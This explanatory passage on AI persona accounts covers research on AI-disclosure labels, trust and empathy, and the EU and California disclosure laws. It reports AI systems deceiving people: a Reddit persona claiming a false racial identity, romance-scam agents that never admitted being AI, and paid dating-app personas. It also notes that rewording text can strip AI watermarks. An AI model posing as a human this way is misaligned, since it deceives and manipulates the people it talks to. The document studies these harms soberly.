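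A reader can check an argument about college athletes without knowing anything about the author. The claim that colleges earn billions from the games is equally relevant whoever wrote it. But empathy consists partly of somebody caring, so a reader who learns that no person wrote the message loses something the words can't replace. Reliability falls between the two, because a patient who can't check medical advice has to rely on its source.

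If this is right, a label should matter more when a text gives readers little to evaluate. News headlines fit this pattern. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which an AI label made headlines seem less accurate, whether or not they were true and whether a person or an AI had written them. The study's researchers thought readers took the label to mean that no human had checked the story.

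AI persona accounts often rely on claims about who is speaking, which are the claims a label would hurt most. The Reddit account that argued "as a Black man" used that identity to give its opinion extra weight, and an AI label would have shown the identity to be false. Gallegos and colleagues tested labels only on messages built on evidence and expert endorsement, but they expect labels to do more damage to personal, human-sounding appeals.

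A label's effect also depends on whether people think AI wrote everything they see or only some of it. Joos and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment with Airbnb profiles that were all written by people. Participants who believed that AI had written every profile trusted the hosts about as much as usual. Those who believed the profiles were a mixture trusted the supposedly AI-written ones less, which the researchers called the Replicant Effect. Social media is a mixture, so this finding suggests that labels there may reduce trust in the labelled accounts more than they would on a service where everyone uses AI.

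When only some posts carry a warning label, readers find the unlabelled ones more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this happens even after researchers explain how the labelling works. A deceptive account without a label could therefore seem more credible because honest accounts carry one.

### Feeling heard

Whether people feel understood depends on both the words and who they think wrote them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises a study, probably the one by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, in which accurately labelled AI and human replies made people feel equally heard. The AI replies were better worded, which roughly offset the penalty from the AI label.

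The penalty extends to people suspected of getting help from AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports an experiment in which every reply came from AI but half were labelled human. Readers found the replies labelled human more empathic, but this effect was weaker the more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit the reply. Someone who writes a careful message to a grieving friend may now get less credit if it is phrased so well that the friend suspects AI.

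### Finding out afterwards

There is little evidence on what happens to people who learn that someone they had talked to was an AI. Researchers usually tell participants the truth at the end of an experiment, after taking all their measurements.

The strongest reaction on record is the outrage on r/changemyview. That outrage came from people who chose to post in a public thread, so it doesn't measure how many users felt that way or how long the feeling lasted.

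People can also object without getting angry. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the conversation more manipulative and wanted harsher penalties for the campaign behind it, but their anger stayed below 2 on a seven-point scale. However, they had seen the instructions before the chat and had not been tricked into a friendship.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) uses a design closer to discovery. Participants rated the author of a text, learned that AI had generated or edited a given percentage of it, and then rated the author again. This measures a first reaction to an invented stranger, so it can't show how someone feels a month after losing a companion they talked to every evening.

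Distrust may also spread to different degrees. A man who discovers that his match on a dating app was a language model might distrust that app, all dating apps, or every stranger who is nice to him online. Only the last would do much damage to social media as a whole, and a rise in anger on the day of discovery wouldn't show how far his distrust had spread.

A good test would measure trust before people met a hidden AI, right after they found out and again some months later. It would need a comparison group who had talked to a human, and it should record behaviour, such as whether people still reply to strangers, as well as opinions. The week-long simulated romance scam came closest to the deception such a test would require, but only 22 people finished it.

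It is also unclear whether people give up an opinion when they learn that a hidden AI talked them into it. The label experiments suggest that they would mostly keep an opinion based on evidence. They might drop one based on an invented life story, if they remember where they got it.

### What the law requires

Disclosure became a legal duty in the European Union on 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026). The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service, from deployers, who use one. California has had a narrower law since July 2019.

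| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| EU, Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate content | Mark the output in a form that software can read | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
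| EU, Article 50(4) | Deployers | Disclose deepfakes and some AI text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| California, section 17941 | Anyone who uses a bot to interact with people in California | Don't use a hidden bot to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote | 1 July 2019 |

Article 50(1) best fits AI persona accounts. According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's guidelines list bots on social networks as an example and keep the exception for obvious cases narrow. An account with an invented job and family isn't an obvious case. But the duty falls on the provider. An operator who builds software that answers strangers automatically may well count as a provider. Someone who copies replies out of ChatGPT is more likely a deployer, to whom Article 50(1) doesn't apply.

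Deployers' duties cover less of what such an account publishes. Greenberg Traurig (2026), another law firm, reports that the draft guidelines treated a realistic picture of an invented person as a deepfake, even if nobody meant to deceive. That would include many profile pictures. But Reed Smith points out that deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 don't need a label, so an operator could keep using an older picture. The rule on text concerns matters of public interest, so it probably wouldn't cover a persona's remarks about its divorce. The Act also exempts text that a human has reviewed if someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

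Platforms have no labelling duty under Article 50 of the EU AI Act just because they carry other people's AI posts. Under the draft guidelines, a company that only distributed AI content was not a deployer, according to Conventus Law. The guidelines aren't binding, and courts may read the Act differently.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies only if someone intends to mislead people about a bot's "artificial identity" and to deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A clear and conspicuous disclosure removes liability. The law could plausibly apply to the dating apps that charged users to message AI personas, if any of those users were in California. A persona used to argue about abortion without trying to sell a product or influence an election would probably be legal,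 as would one used only to get people to engage with its posts.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would have widened the law, stalled in committee on 29 August 2025. BillTrack50's *CA AB410* (2025) says the bill would have required bots to disclose what they were at first contact and to answer truthfully when asked. The second requirement would have applied directly to the romance-scam agent, since none of the models tested in that role admitted to being AI.

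### Why deceptive operators may not comply

The label experiments suggest that these laws will do little to make a good argument less persuasive. That isn't a reason to drop them, because labels would still expose a fake majority and let people decide whether they want an AI as a friend. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their results don't show whether labels help in feeds, where users may not know who or what wrote a post.

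They argue that rules should also require operators to disclose their purpose, because this disclosure halved the chatbot's effect in their experiment. EU law already requires political advertisements to name their sponsor, but that law doesn't cover chatbots. An operator could give a false purpose, so they want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

Complying with any of these rules would defeat the purpose of a deceptive account, such as a romance scammer's AI girlfriend. Even honest users have a reason not to disclose that they use AI, because disclosure makes people trust them less, and readers may find unlabelled posts more credible.

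According to Faegre Drinker (2026), breaches of Article 50 of the EU AI Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Act also covers providers outside the EU who put systems on the market or into service there (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An anonymous operator in another country, running a freely downloadable model on a private computer, has much less to fear from these penalties than a company with offices and customers.

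An authority also has to find an unlabelled AI account before it can punish anyone for the missing label. Machine-readable marks could help identify AI-generated pictures, but retyping a short reply or having another model reword it may destroy any mark in the text. Enforcement will therefore depend largely on the same imperfect classifiers, operator mistakes and tips from AI companies that expose such accounts today.

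The laws may still be useful after an account is discovered. Prosecutors who can prove that a company ran AI personas without telling users may not need to show that any particular user believed them or lost money. That would make it much easier to bring a case against a business like the dating-app studio, if a court had jurisdiction over it.
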